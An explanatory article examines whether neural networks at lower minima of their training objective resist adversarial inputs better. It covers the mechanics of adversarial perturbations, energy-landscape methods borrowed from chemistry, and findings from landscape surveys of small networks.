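# Do neural networks in lower minima of the training objective resist adversarial inputs better?

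## The training objective, its minima and adversarial sensitivity

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of the network's mistakes on labelled examples. An adversarial input is a correctly classified example that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. In the usual illustration, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it as another animal after a change too faint for a person to notice.

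Training can end at many different settings of the weights, some with a lower value of the training objective than others. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, collected many such settings for a small network and concluded that the lower ones tend to resist altered inputs better. Understanding this claim requires some terms from research on optimisation and robustness, two fields that developed separately.

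### The network and its objective

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a feedforward network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed activation function to every entry of the result, except that the last layer applies no activation function. A common choice of activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and biases, written together as W, determine the network's output f_W(x) for every input x. In classification, the output contains one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

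The training objective is a function of W. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, a survey that carries methods from molecular science over to machine learning, write it in the form

E(W) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_W(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

where the sum runs over the N training examples xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy: convert the scores to probabilities, take the probability of the correct class, and take minus its logarithm. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.105, and a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.693. The last term adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the sum by a constant λ, which the experimenter picks in advance to discourage large weights and with them overfitting.

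The clean loss is the average loss without the penalty, and it can rank two networks differently from the full objective. Suppose one network has a clean loss of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.05, while another has a clean loss of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.14. The first has the lower objective (0.15 against 0.18) although it fits the data worse. Since the hypothesis is about the full objective, a network can count as lower because it has smaller weights or because it fits the data better.

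Ballard and colleagues treat the training objective as a landscape, with the network's weights as coordinates and the value of the objective as height. Landscape papers call this value the network's energy because, in a molecule's landscape, the coordinates are the positions of the atoms and the height is potential energy.

### Stationary points

At a stationary point the gradient of the objective is zero, so a small step does not change the objective's value to first order. The curvature there depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Course notes from Queen's University classify the point by the Hessian's eigenvalues. If all of them are positive, the point is a strict local minimum, and if all are negative, it is a strict local maximum. If there are eigenvalues of both signs, it is a saddle, where the objective rises in some directions and falls in others. If some are zero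 and the rest share a sign, the Hessian alone does not determine the type of point.

A local minimum is lower than all nearby values. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* defines the global minimum as the lowest value over the entire domain. Gradient-based training follows the local slope, so it is not generally guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

A neural network's training objective can have exactly flat directions. Adding the same constant to every output score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so without a penalty on the output biases the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at every minimum. Ballard and colleagues remove this zero eigenvalue by penalising all the weights, biases included. They also report that a larger penalty coefficient λ simplifies the landscape and leaves fewer minima, so the choice of λ partly determines which minima there are to compare.

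ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so its second derivative does not exist there. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) reports that the numerically computed Hessian was neither symmetric nor stable with ReLU. Replacing ReLU with a very close smooth approximation for that calculation gave eigenvalues that were all positive at the minima, though most were very small. This means the points were true minima but nearly flat in most directions.

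Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the network's position in weight space but not the function it computes. Because of this symmetry, a layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same energy and the same response to every input. We would learn nothing about robustness from comparing these copies, and Wang and colleagues kept only minima with different energies.

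The network and the objective determine whether minima at clearly different heights exist. Petersen and Zech prove that the objective has no "spurious valleys", regions below some height that are cut off from every global minimum, if the loss is convex and the network has one hidden layer with at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The proof assumes that a global minimum exists and that the activation function is not a polynomial. Their objective has no weight penalty. Wang and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that local minima above the global minimum can occur with such a penalty.

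Petersen and Zech also give a rough argument for why high minima should be rare. For the squared loss, the Hessian is the sum of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a second matrix that grows in proportion to the network's errors on the training examples. In a large network, the second matrix probably has some negative eigenvalues. It dominates when the errors are large, so a stationary point there is likely to be a saddle, whereas any negative curvature is slight when the errors are small. This is intuition, not a theorem about particular networks, but it suggests that a search for minima will find mostly low ones.

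### How a small perturbation flips a label

Petersen and Zech call x′ an adversarial example to x when x′ lies within a set distance of x, both belong to the same true class, and the classifier gets x right and x′ wrong. This maximum distance is the perturbation bound, ε, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure it. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, so an attacker under an l∞ bound may shift every pixel of an image by up to ε. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

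A linear classifier with two features shows the mechanism. Let the score be 3x₁ − 4x₂, where a positive score predicts class +1 and a negative score predicts class −1. The input (0.5, 0.25) belongs to class +1 and scores 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the classifier is correct. An attacker with an l∞ bound of 0.08 lowers the first feature and raises the second by 0.08 each. The new input (0.42, 0.33) scores 1.26 − 1.32 = −0.06, and the predicted label flips.

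The best l∞ attack changes each feature by the full ε, using the sign of its weight to choose the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong class. This changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as derived in lecture notes from MIT. That sum is 7 here, so any ε above 0.5/7, or about 0.071, is enough to change the prediction. Under an l2 bound, the best attack moves the input along the weight vector, whose length is 5, and needs a change longer than 0.5/5 = 0.1.

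The l∞ attack needs a much smaller ε when a model has more features. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) expresses the change in a linear model's score as ε·m·n, for n features with an average absolute weight of m. For example, suppose a 28-by-28 image has pixel values between 0 and 1, and each of the 784 weights is 0.1 or −0.1. A score of 0.5 then changes sign once ε passes about 0.0064, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The paper concludes that high dimension can produce adversarial examples even in a linear model.

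In these examples, the margin and the Lipschitz constant determine whether a perturbation can flip the label. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. With a single signed score, as above, it is that score multiplied by the correct label, here 0.5. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change, here 5 in the l2 norm and 7 in the l∞ norm. Petersen and Zech prove that if an input has margin s and the score has Lipschitz constant C, no perturbation smaller than s/C can flip the label. Such a perturbation changes the score by less than s, so the score cannot reach zero. For a linear classifier the bound is exact, and here it gives the thresholds 0.1 and 0.071.

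The same guarantee holds for a deeper network, but it is often weak because the true Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Petersen and Zech bound this constant using the largest absolute weight B, the largest layer width d and the number of hidden layers L. For ReLU networks and the l∞ norm, the bound is (B·d) raised to the power L + 1. With three hidden layers of 25 neurons, no wider input or output, and a largest absolute weight of 1, the bound is 25⁴ = 390,625. Halving the largest absolute weight divides it by 16. Petersen and Zech note that the bound is pessimistic, since the network may be far less steep near a given input. But it links the size of the weights, which the training objective penalises, to the network's sensitivity to its input.

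An argument in the other direction relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Within each piece, the gradient of the score with respect to the input acts as the weight vector. Petersen and Zech show that if the piece is large enough and no input of another true class lies too close, a perturbation slightly longer than the margin divided by the length of this gradient produces an adversarial example. A smaller margin or a larger gradient therefore makes the network easier to attack.

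Researchers can compare networks by their robust error, the share of inputs in a dataset that some allowed perturbation causes a network to misclassify. An attack gives a lower bound on robust error, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Formal verification gives an upper bound, since it counts every input it cannot prove safe as an error. The sign attack is the strongest possible against a linear model under an l∞ bound, so in that case the two bounds coincide. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports robust error for logistic regression, a linear method, on telling handwritten 3s from 7s. With a strong penalty on either the absolute weights or their squares, test error on unaltered digits stayed at about 4%, but under the sign attack it was 43% with the absolute penalty and 64% with the squared one.

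### Three meanings of "lower"

The hypothesis is that, among the minima of one training objective, networks at lower energy tend to be less sensitive to bounded changes in the input and therefore more robust to adversarial inputs. Sensitivity here means the volume of a box that contains every output the network can give when the input changes within that bound.

In this form, the hypothesis is about minima that have different energies but were reached with the same data, architecture and λ. Testing it requires several trained networks.

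"Lower loss" can also refer to the result of training one network for longer. This compares earlier and later points of a single run, most of which are not minima. Loss and adversarial sensitivity may well be correlated across minima but not along the path to any one of them, or the reverse. A finding about early stopping therefore does not settle the question about minima, though it bears on what a practitioner should expect from lowering the loss.

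The remaining meaning changes the objective itself. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbation of each example:

E_adv(W) = (1/N) Σ max ℓ(f_W(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) + λ‖W‖², with the maximum over every δ within the bound ε

In practice an attack only approximates the maximum loss. A method by Kolter and Wong, which Wang and colleagues used for comparison, instead minimises a provable upper bound on that loss. Either way, a low value has a direct connection to robustness that a low clean loss lacks. If the true worst-case cross-entropy on an example is below 0.693, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed perturbation, so the predicted label cannot change. An average worst-case loss of 0.07 therefore limits the robust error on the training data to about 10%. A clean loss of 0.07 limits only the ordinary training error in this way. Success with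 adversarial training is thus not evidence that lower minima of an ordinary objective are robust.

### The argument as four premises

Getting from "lower minimum" to "more robust network" takes four steps, and each of them could fail while the others hold.

1. Distinct minima of the same objective differ in energy. If they all sat at nearly the same height, there would be little for sensitivity to vary with.
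2. Lower energy goes with a smaller change of output when the input moves. The objective contains no term for this. It measures the loss at the training examples themselves plus the size of the weights, so any connection has to arise indirectly.
3. A smaller change of output means fewer changed labels. Wang and colleagues put this forward as a hypothesis of their own: shrink the set of outputs that a perturbed input can reach, and less of it should cross into another class. How much crosses depends on the margin as well.
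4. What holds on the training data holds on new data. Petersen and Zech distinguish the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training sample, from the risk, which is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. A network overfits when its risk is much larger than its empirical risk. Energy is a training quantity, whereas an attacker is free to start from an input that the network has never seen, so both the low loss and the low sensitivity have to carry over.

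## Landscape methods from computational chemistry

Testing the hypothesis requires many minima of one training objective, but an ordinary training run produces only one network. Chemists have long had a similar problem because a molecule's potential energy can have an enormous number of minima. Wang and colleagues used the chemists' methods to find the 763 minima in their study.

### From molecules to networks

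A minimum of a molecule's potential energy is a stable structure, since any small rearrangement of the atoms raises the energy. Niroomand, Dicks and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into machine learning models from chemical physics*, match the terms of the two fields:

| Molecule | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Coordinates of the atoms | Weights |
| Potential energy | Value of the training objective |
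| Stable structure | Minimum |
| Most stable structure | Global minimum |
| Temperature | A number that controls the search |

The analogy with molecules is not exact. Niroomand and Wales (2023) point out in *Physics-Inspired Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* that a molecule is in equilibrium only at a minimum, whereas a network gives predictions at any setting of its weights. Transition states also lose their physical meaning. In chemistry, a transition state's height gives the energy a molecule needs to change from one structure to another, but a trained network does not move between minima on its own. A transition state may still affect which minimum an optimiser reaches during training.

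A bigger difference is that a low value of the training objective is only a proxy for what people want from a network. A molecule in equilibrium at low temperature is in its lowest-energy structure, so a chemist who finds that structure learns something about the real molecule. The training objective depends only on the training data, and Niroomand and colleagues warn that its value is an imperfect guide to performance on new data.

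### Collecting minima

The basic operation is local minimisation, which starts from some setting of the weights and moves downhill until the gradient is almost zero. Newton's method does this in few steps by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which gives long steps in flat directions and short steps in steep ones. But each step takes a lot of computation for a large network, since the Hessian for 10,000 weights has 100 million entries.

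L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno) approximates Newton's step without forming this matrix. It estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed over the last few steps, storing two numbers per weight for each remembered step. Trygubenko and Wales, in *A Doubly Nudged Elastic Band Method for Finding Transition States*, kept four steps in memory, which for 10,000 weights would be 80,000 numbers.

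Machine learning researchers commonly minimise from several random starting points. Niroomand and colleagues consider this of limited use for physical systems, where basin-hopping is a popular alternative. Wales and Doye, in *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters*, describe it with a transformed energy:

Ẽ(X) = the energy of the minimum that local minimisation reaches from X

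Every point in a minimum's basin gets the same value of Ẽ, so the landscape turns into a staircase of flat steps. The minima keep their energies, but the slopes that a search would otherwise have to climb between them disappear. The search on this staircase repeats four operations:

1. Change every weight of the current minimum by a random amount.
2. Run a local minimisation from there to reach a new minimum.
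3. Accept the new minimum if its energy is lower. If its energy is higher by Δ, accept it with probability exp(−Δ/kT).
4. Continue from the new minimum after an acceptance, or from the old one after a rejection.

The acceptance test is the Metropolis rule. The experimenter picks the value of kT, which in physics is the Boltzmann constant times the temperature. Suppose the current minimum has an energy of 0.30 and kT is 0.02. The search then accepts a minimum at 0.32 with probability exp(−1), or 37%, and a minimum at 0.36 with probability exp(−3), or 5%. If kT is 0.1 instead, the probability for the minimum at 0.36 rises to 55%. Raising kT therefore makes the search more likely to leave the best minima it has found.

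Wales and Doye tested basin-hopping on clusters of atoms that attract and repel each other according to a simple formula, the Lennard-Jones potential. They found all the lowest-energy structures then known for clusters of up to 110 atoms, and three new ones. For the 75-atom cluster, however, only 4 of 100 runs of 5,000 steps each found the global minimum. The other runs got stuck in a different geometric family of structures and ended at the lowest-energy one in that family. At a 4% success rate, it takes 74 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the global minimum.

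This kind of trapping occurs on landscapes with several funnels, which are groups of minima that each lead down to their own lowest minimum. Doye, Wales and Miller explain in *Thermodynamics and the Global Optimization of Lennard-Jones clusters* why basin-hopping can succeed on these landscapes. At a low temperature, a search strongly favours the global minimum but cannot cross between funnels, and at a high temperature it crosses easily but rarely stays in the right funnel. The staircase transformation makes the transition between these behaviours more gradual, so at intermediate temperatures the search can cross between funnels and still has a good chance of being at the global minimum.

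### Finding the passes between minima

Basin-hopping finds minima but gives no information about the barriers between them. The chemists Murrell and Laidler proved that the highest point on the lowest path between two minima is a transition state, which has exactly one downward direction. If it had a second, shifting the path in that direction would lower the path's highest point.

Transition states are harder to find than minima because going downhill leads away from them. A double-ended search starts from two known minima and looks for a path between them. In the elastic-band method, the path is a chain of intermediate weight settings, called images, which initially lie on a straight line between the two minima. The algorithm moves the images downhill, while imaginary springs between neighbouring images keep them from sliding all the way into the minima.

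Adding the spring forces to the downhill forces works poorly. Where the path bends, the springs cut the corner by pulling images off the path. The slope also drags images along the path away from the transition state, where they are most useful. Stiffer springs stop the sliding but make the corner-cutting worse. The "nudged" elastic band therefore applies the downhill force only at right angles to the path and the spring force only along it.

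Trygubenko and Wales found that L-BFGS was unstable with the nudged band except on simple rearrangements of atoms. Their "doubly nudged" band made L-BFGS stable by restoring the part of the sideways spring force that is at right angles to the sideways downhill force. On rearrangements of a seven-atom cluster, L-BFGS was more than ten times as fast as an older minimiser applied to the same band.

The band locates each transition state only roughly. Every image that is higher than both its neighbours is a candidate, and eigenvector-following refines it by stepping uphill in the direction of lowest curvature and downhill in all the others until the gradient vanishes. The algorithm then takes a small step from the transition state to either side along the downward direction and follows the steepest descent to a minimum. The two minima it reaches may not be the ones the search was meant to connect.

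Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the whole procedure to small networks that learn the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This required unusual precision because, with a single hidden neuron, one transition state was only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ higher than an adjacent minimum. They tightened the convergence criteria and checked every transition state with exact second derivatives.

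Each search adds its transition states, and any new minima, to a database. To connect two distant minima, Trygubenko and Wales repeatedly search between the closest pair that would extend the chain from either end. These short searches work better than one long band because a straight line is usually a better first guess over a short distance. If a search fails, they try up to twice more, each time with 50% more images. To survey a whole landscape, Mehta and colleagues systematically tried to connect pairs of minima.

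The Cambridge group has separate free programs for different parts of this work. GMIN runs basin-hopping, OPTIM finds transition states and the paths down from them, and PATHSAMPLE distributes jobs to OPTIM and organises the database. Ballard and colleagues also used PELE, a Python landscape explorer, with an interface for machine learning.

### Drawing a disconnectivity graph

A disconnectivity graph reduces the database to the energies of the minima and the barriers between them. For example, suppose the database contains four minima with energies A = 0.10, B = 0.14, C = 0.17 and D = 0.23. It also contains four transition states, with energies of 0.22 between A and B, 0.28 between C and D, 0.36 between B and C, and 0.43 between A and D.

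To draw the graph, raise a threshold in steps of 0.05 and group together any minima that a path can connect without rising above it. At 0.20, A, B and C are separate, and D is still above the threshold. At 0.25, A and B form a group. C and D form another at 0.30. Nothing changes at 0.35, and at 0.40 the pass between B and C unites all four. Each branch ends at the energy of its minimum, and branches join at the threshold where their groups unite:

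```
0.40        ┌───────┴───────┐
0.35        │               │
0.30        │           ┌───┴───┐
0.25    ┌───┴───┐       │       │
0.23    │       │       │       D
0.20    │       │       │
0.17    │       │       C
0.14    │       B
0.10    A
```

The direct pass between A and D does not affect the graph because, at 0.43, it is higher than the route through B and C, which never rises above 0.36. *Energy landscape analysis based on the Ising model* (2024), a tutorial that uses these graphs for brain activity, explains that the horizontal positions have no meaning and only keep the branches apart.

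A landscape with one funnel appears as a single main stem, with side branches that join it over low barriers. Several long stems that join only near the top indicate several funnels. In the hypothesis about robustness, "lower" refers only to the heights of the branch ends, so A is lower than C whether the pass between them is at 0.36 or at 3.6. The barriers matter in practice because a search that cannot cross them will miss the minima on the other side.

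### Basin width and heat capacity

Two minima with the same energy can differ in flatness. Close to a minimum, the objective is approximately quadratic, and it rises along each eigenvector of the Hessian by half the eigenvalue times the squared distance. The weights for which the objective is below a given height therefore fill an ellipsoid, whose volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the eigenvalues. Since this product can be extremely large or small, the Cambridge group works with its logarithm, which is larger for narrower basins.

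With two weights, for example, eigenvalues of 4 and 1 have a log product of 1.39, and eigenvalues of 0.04 and 1 have one of −3.22. The basin with the lower log product has ten times the area.

Niroomand and colleagues suggest that the log product could help select robust minima, but they use "robust" to mean performing well on unseen test data, not resisting adversarial inputs.

Width also affects the landscape's heat capacity. For a physical system, heat capacity is the energy needed to raise the temperature by one unit. The same quantity exists for a training objective if we imagine a system that visits the minima at random, with probabilities that depend on their energy E and on the width of their basins:

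probability ∝ exp(−E/kT) / √(product of the Hessian eigenvalues)

As the temperature rises, a basin's width matters more relative to its energy. Suppose the narrow basin in the example above has an energy of 0.10 and the wide one an energy of 0.16. The system spends 98% of its time in the narrow basin at kT = 0.01, but 75% of its time in the wide one at kT = 0.05. The average energy rises steeply during this shift, which produces a peak in the heat capacity at kT ≈ 0.017.

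Ballard and colleagues plotted this curve for a network with three hidden neurons, then recalculated it with only the lowest minima to see which ones produced each peak. The two lowest minima accounted for a peak near kT = 0.2. A peak near 9 required the lowest 124 minima, and the largest peak, near 20, appeared only when they included the 153rd. The quadratic approximation fails at this minimum because one of its Hessian eigenvalues is exceptionally small. The peak's exact size and position are therefore unreliable, but it still indicates that the minimum is of a different kind.

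Niroomand and colleagues want to use such peaks to find minima that classify different inputs well, and to combine them into more accurate ensembles. But the peaks also show a difficulty in testing whether energy predicts sensitivity. If a network's lower minima are also narrower, comparing low minima with high ones also compares narrow minima with wide ones.

### Where the methods stop working

Niroomand and colleagues estimate that the approach is feasible for up to perhaps 10,000 variables. Storing a Hessian of that size in double precision takes 0.8 gigabytes, and one for a million weights would take 8 terabytes. Some versions of eigenvector-following avoid computing the full matrix, but the log product requires all its eigenvalues. The number of minima also grows rapidly with network size. The Cambridge group hopes that lessons from small networks will transfer to much larger ones, but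 this is unconfirmed.

The transition-state searches also require continuous first and second derivatives. Ballard et al. and Mehta et al. used tanh, a smooth activation function that meets this requirement. ReLU does not, so the Hessian of a ReLU network's loss is unreliable. Basin-hopping can still run on such a network because L-BFGS uses only gradients. But without a reliable Hessian, researchers cannot measure a basin's width or confirm that a stationary point has exactly one downward direction.

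Using tanh creates more symmetric copies of each minimum, because reversing the sign of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, as swapping neurons does. Niroomand and Wales count at least n! × 2ⁿ equivalent settings for a layer of n neurons, or about 3.7 billion for ten neurons. Mehta and colleagues compute the energies very precisely and treat minima with equal energies as one. This could also merge two minima that have the same energy but aren't symmetric copies. Such a pair would be useful here, because energy could not explain any difference in their sensitivity.

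Exactly flat directions mainly cause problems in the search for transition states. L-BFGS works despite the zero eigenvalue that comes from unpenalised output biases. But a transition-state search depends on distinguishing directions that curve upward from those that curve downward. A direction with zero curvature does neither, so the algorithm has to remove it with extra calculations. Mehta and colleagues avoided this by penalising the biases too. They also excluded stationary points with an eigenvalue smaller than 10⁻⁹ in magnitude, about a tenth of the smallest eigenvalue they considered genuine.

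The search may miss some minima. Wales and Doye cite an estimate of about 10⁶⁰ minima for a cluster of 147 atoms. Mehta and colleagues chose the exclusive-or problem partly because its networks are small enough that a search can list almost all their minima. A search of a larger network finds only a sample, and the Metropolis rule biases that sample toward low energies. A correlation between energy and sensitivity in the sample may not hold for higher minima, which the search rarely visits.

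### Tools for larger networks

For larger networks, recent tools examine a small slice of the landscape around one trained network. In *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles*, Geniesse, Chen and colleagues (2024) start with the three or four Hessian eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions in which the loss curves most strongly. They shift the weights along combinations of these directions and compute the loss at each point of a regular grid. They used 41 points per direction, so a slice with three directions contains 68,921 points.

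They then connect each point to its nearest neighbours and raise a threshold, recording where separate groups of points appear and where they merge. The resulting merge tree looks much like a disconnectivity graph. But each branch ends at a grid point that is lower than its neighbours within the slice, and the loss may still fall in one of the many directions outside the slice. A merge tree therefore does not identify the distinct minima needed to test the hypothesis.

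*Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source Python package that usually samples two to five directions. The package condenses the merge tree into one number, the saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD). For each minimum in the slice, it calculates the rise in loss to the saddle where the minimum's branch merges, as a fraction of the whole range of loss values. It multiplies this by the fraction of grid points in the minimum's basin, then averages the results across minima. For example, if a slice has two minima with rises of 0.1 and 0.4 and basins containing 20% and 50% of the points, SMAD is (0.02 + 0.20)/2 = 0.11. A lower value means a smoother landscape.

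Chen and colleagues calculated SMAD for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and found values of 0.130 for a well-fitted network, 0.234 for an underfitted one and 0.294 for an overfitted one. The overfitted network had the least smooth landscape even though it classified all of its training images correctly. It classified only 55% of the test images correctly. The networks were trained with different amounts of data and different weight penalties, so this is not a comparison between minima of one objective.

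SMAD also measures something different from flatness. Between steps 20,000 and 40,000 of one training run of the language model BERT, SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065, while the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues increased tenfold. By these measures, the landscape became smoother overall while the region around the network became sharper.

A slice with too few directions can show barriers that do not exist in the full landscape. In a network that predicts the outcomes of chemical reactions, Chen and colleagues found basins that looked separate in a slice with three directions but belonged to a single valley in a slice with five. Computing time rises quickly as directions are added. On one A100 graphics processor, a slice took 73 seconds with two directions and 927 seconds with three.

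## What landscape surveys of small networks found

Researchers have used these methods to collect hundreds or thousands of minima for several small networks. Most surveys compare the minima by how well they classify new data. Mehta and colleagues also varied the inputs to their exclusive-or networks and examined how the networks responded, which bears more directly on adversarial inputs.

### Minima at nearly the same height

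Ballard and colleagues surveyed a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. The network had 784 inputs, one per pixel, a single hidden layer of 10 neurons, and 10 outputs, for a total of 7,960 weights and biases. They trained it on 1,000 images and found 142 minima, all with similar energies and in a single funnel. The results were much the same for the other values of λ they tried.

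The minima also had similar error rates. They misclassified between 13.3% and 16.2% of 10,000 test images, with a mean of 14.8% and a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. The energies and error rates both varied so little that a network at a lower minimum could not be much better than one at a higher minimum.

Networks with the same error rate did not always make the same errors. For each pair of minima, Ballard and colleagues calculated the share of test images that exactly one of the two networks misclassified. For two networks that each misclassify 14.8% of the images, this share can range from 0, when they fail on the same images, to 29.6%, when they never fail on the same one. The minima formed groups that made similar errors within a group and different errors between groups. Ballard and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to store all the information in the training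 images, so different minima kept different parts of it. Networks with nearly the same energy can therefore compute noticeably different functions, and they could also respond differently to altered inputs in ways that energy would not explain.

In another of their problems, networks at higher minima differed more in their errors from the network at the global minimum. The task was to predict which of four possible structures a cluster of three atoms will settle into from a given starting position. With the three distances between the atoms as inputs, networks with three, four, five and six hidden neurons had 162, 2,559, 4,752 and 19,045 minima, respectively. Networks at low minima made nearly the same errors as the one at the global minimum. When a network at a higher minimum was compared with the one at the global minimum, the share of cases that only one of them misclassified rose to between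 0.2 and 0.4.

A later version of this problem used only two of the distances and compared the minima on test data. The measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a random member of a class higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ballard and colleagues compared the global minimum with the best of all the minima they found for a network of the same size, including those from other values of λ. No other minimum did significantly better than the global one. This is the clearest support in these surveys for the idea that a lower minimum is a better network, but the test inputs were unaltered.

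### The exclusive-or networks

Mehta and colleagues chose a problem with four inputs. The correct answer is 0 for (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 for (0,1) and (1,0). Their networks had two inputs, one hidden layer of one to six tanh neurons, and two outputs, which give the probabilities of the answers 0 and 1. The largest network had 32 weights and biases. They used the cross-entropy objective with a weight penalty, and varied its coefficient λ from 0.1 down to 0.000001 by factors of ten.

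At the smallest λ, some minima of the networks with one or two hidden neurons misclassified at least one of the four inputs. With three or more hidden neurons, every minimum fitted the data except a trivial one where all the weights are zero. The minima were also much closer in energy, and the vertical scale of the disconnectivity graph shrank by a factor of 5,000 between two and three hidden neurons.

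Here too, a larger λ left fewer minima. With six hidden neurons and λ = 0.01, only two remained besides the trivial one. The penalty on the weights is bowl-shaped, and as λ increases, a minimum merges with a neighbouring transition state and disappears, much as a small dent in a slope disappears when the slope is tilted far enough. The stronger penalty also made the networks less confident. They gave the correct answer a probability of 0.85 to 0.91 at λ = 0.01, and at least 0.99 at λ = 0.001 and below.

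A network can be insensitive to perturbations and still be useless as a classifier. At the trivial minimum, all the weights are zero and the network gives both answers a probability of 0.5 for every input, so no perturbation can change its output. This minimum is high, with a clean loss of 0.693, compared with about 0.01 or less for a network that gives every correct answer a probability of at least 0.99.

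Some of the other minima did not use all their hidden neurons. Mehta and colleagues counted a weight as zero if its magnitude was 10⁻¹⁰ or less, and called networks with more zero weights sparser. Of the two minima at λ = 0.01, one used all six hidden neurons and the other used three. At λ = 0.001 and the next two smaller values, they found minima with zero, one or two neurons disconnected. At λ = 10⁻⁶, every minimum used all six.

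These sparse minima occur because the landscape of a larger network contains the stationary points of smaller ones. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons is at a stationary point, and we add a fourth neuron whose weights are all zero. Its output is tanh(0) = 0, so neither the predictions nor the penalty changes. Mehta and colleagues prove that the gradient is still zero. The new point can be a minimum or a saddle, and a larger λ makes a minimum more likely because it increases the penalty for moving the new weights away from zero. Two hidden neurons can compute the exclusive-or function, but in the six-neuron network the two-neuron solution was a saddle with four downward directions.

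Mehta and colleagues varied both inputs from −0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.015 and mapped each network's output at the roughly 18,000 resulting points. They judged the maps by the rule that the output should be 0 if the two inputs differ by at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The sparser networks followed this rule better. Some other networks wrongly gave 1 in regions along the line from (0,1) to (1,0), which passes through points where the two inputs are nearly equal. Mehta and colleagues concluded that sparser networks are more robust, but that a robust network need not be sparse. They suggested that the more sensitive networks may be more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

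However, this is not the only rule that classifies all four training inputs correctly. Another gives 1 when the sum of an input's two coordinates is between 0.5 and 1.5, and 0 otherwise. Under either rule, no l∞ perturbation smaller than 0.25 can change the label of any training input. The rules disagree about points such as (0.5, 0.5), which is 0 under the original rule and 1 under the alternative. A network that departs from the original rule is therefore not necessarily easier to attack at the four training inputs.

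The study also does not establish whether lower minima were more robust. Mehta and colleagues inspected the maps of selected minima and related what they saw to sparsity, not energy. Their "optimal" minimum is the one with no more non-zero weights than necessary, which need not be the lowest. Comparing sparse networks from different values of λ would not help, because each λ defines a different objective. The maps show that minima of the same objective can fit the training data equally well and still respond differently to other inputs. The main study in the later sections, by Wang and colleagues, shares three authors with this one and ranks the minima by energy.

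### Lower minima and new data

In *Machine learning landscapes and predictions for patient outcomes*, Das and Wales (2017) studied how well neural networks perform on new patients. They used hospital measurements to predict which critical-care patients would die in hospital. For one network with four inputs and five hidden neurons, they mapped the whole landscape and found 1,997 minima in a single funnel. They took this shape as a sign that no very different set of weights would predict equally well.

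For each combination of measurements, Das and Wales report the highest test AUC that any minimum achieved, which was about 0.84 for these four. They do not compare each minimum's training loss with its test AUC, so we cannot tell from their results whether the lower minima predicted better. Choosing the best minimum by its test score also somewhat inflates that score.

The choice of patients for training could also affect the AUC. Das and Wales repeated some calculations with five random divisions of the patients into training and test sets. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.004 for a combination of measurements available for 10,888 patients, but 0.081 for another combination available for only 162. With a small dataset, a difference in AUC between two minima may therefore reflect which examples happened to be in the test set.

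Wrong labels in the training data can weaken the link between low loss and good predictions. Chitturi, Verpoort and colleagues (2020), in *New insights from loss function landscapes of neural networks*, returned to the three-atom problem with a network of 10 hidden neurons and 1,000 training examples. They replaced a fixed share of the training labels with wrong ones chosen at random, but left the test labels correct. For the more varied of their two main sets of starting positions, they found:

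| Wrong training labels | Minima | Test AUC of the lowest minimum | Mean test AUC of all minima | Standard deviation of test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 122 | 0.732 | 0.733 | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 266 | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.0043 |
| 50% | 394 | 0.706 | 0.699 | 0.0083 |
| 100% | 490 | 0.336 | 0.340 | 0.013 |

With half the labels wrong, the networks still predicted the test data fairly well. They had mostly learned from the correct labels, with an average AUC of 0.760 on the correctly labelled training examples and 0.539 on the mislabelled ones. When every label was wrong, the test AUC fell below the 0.5 that guessing would give, because the networks had learned to avoid the right answer.

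Chitturi and colleagues coloured the minima in their disconnectivity graphs by test AUC. When the labels were correct, low minima tended to do well on both training and test data. As the share of wrong labels grew, the minima with better test scores appeared at higher losses, because some low minima had fitted wrong labels that some higher minima had not.

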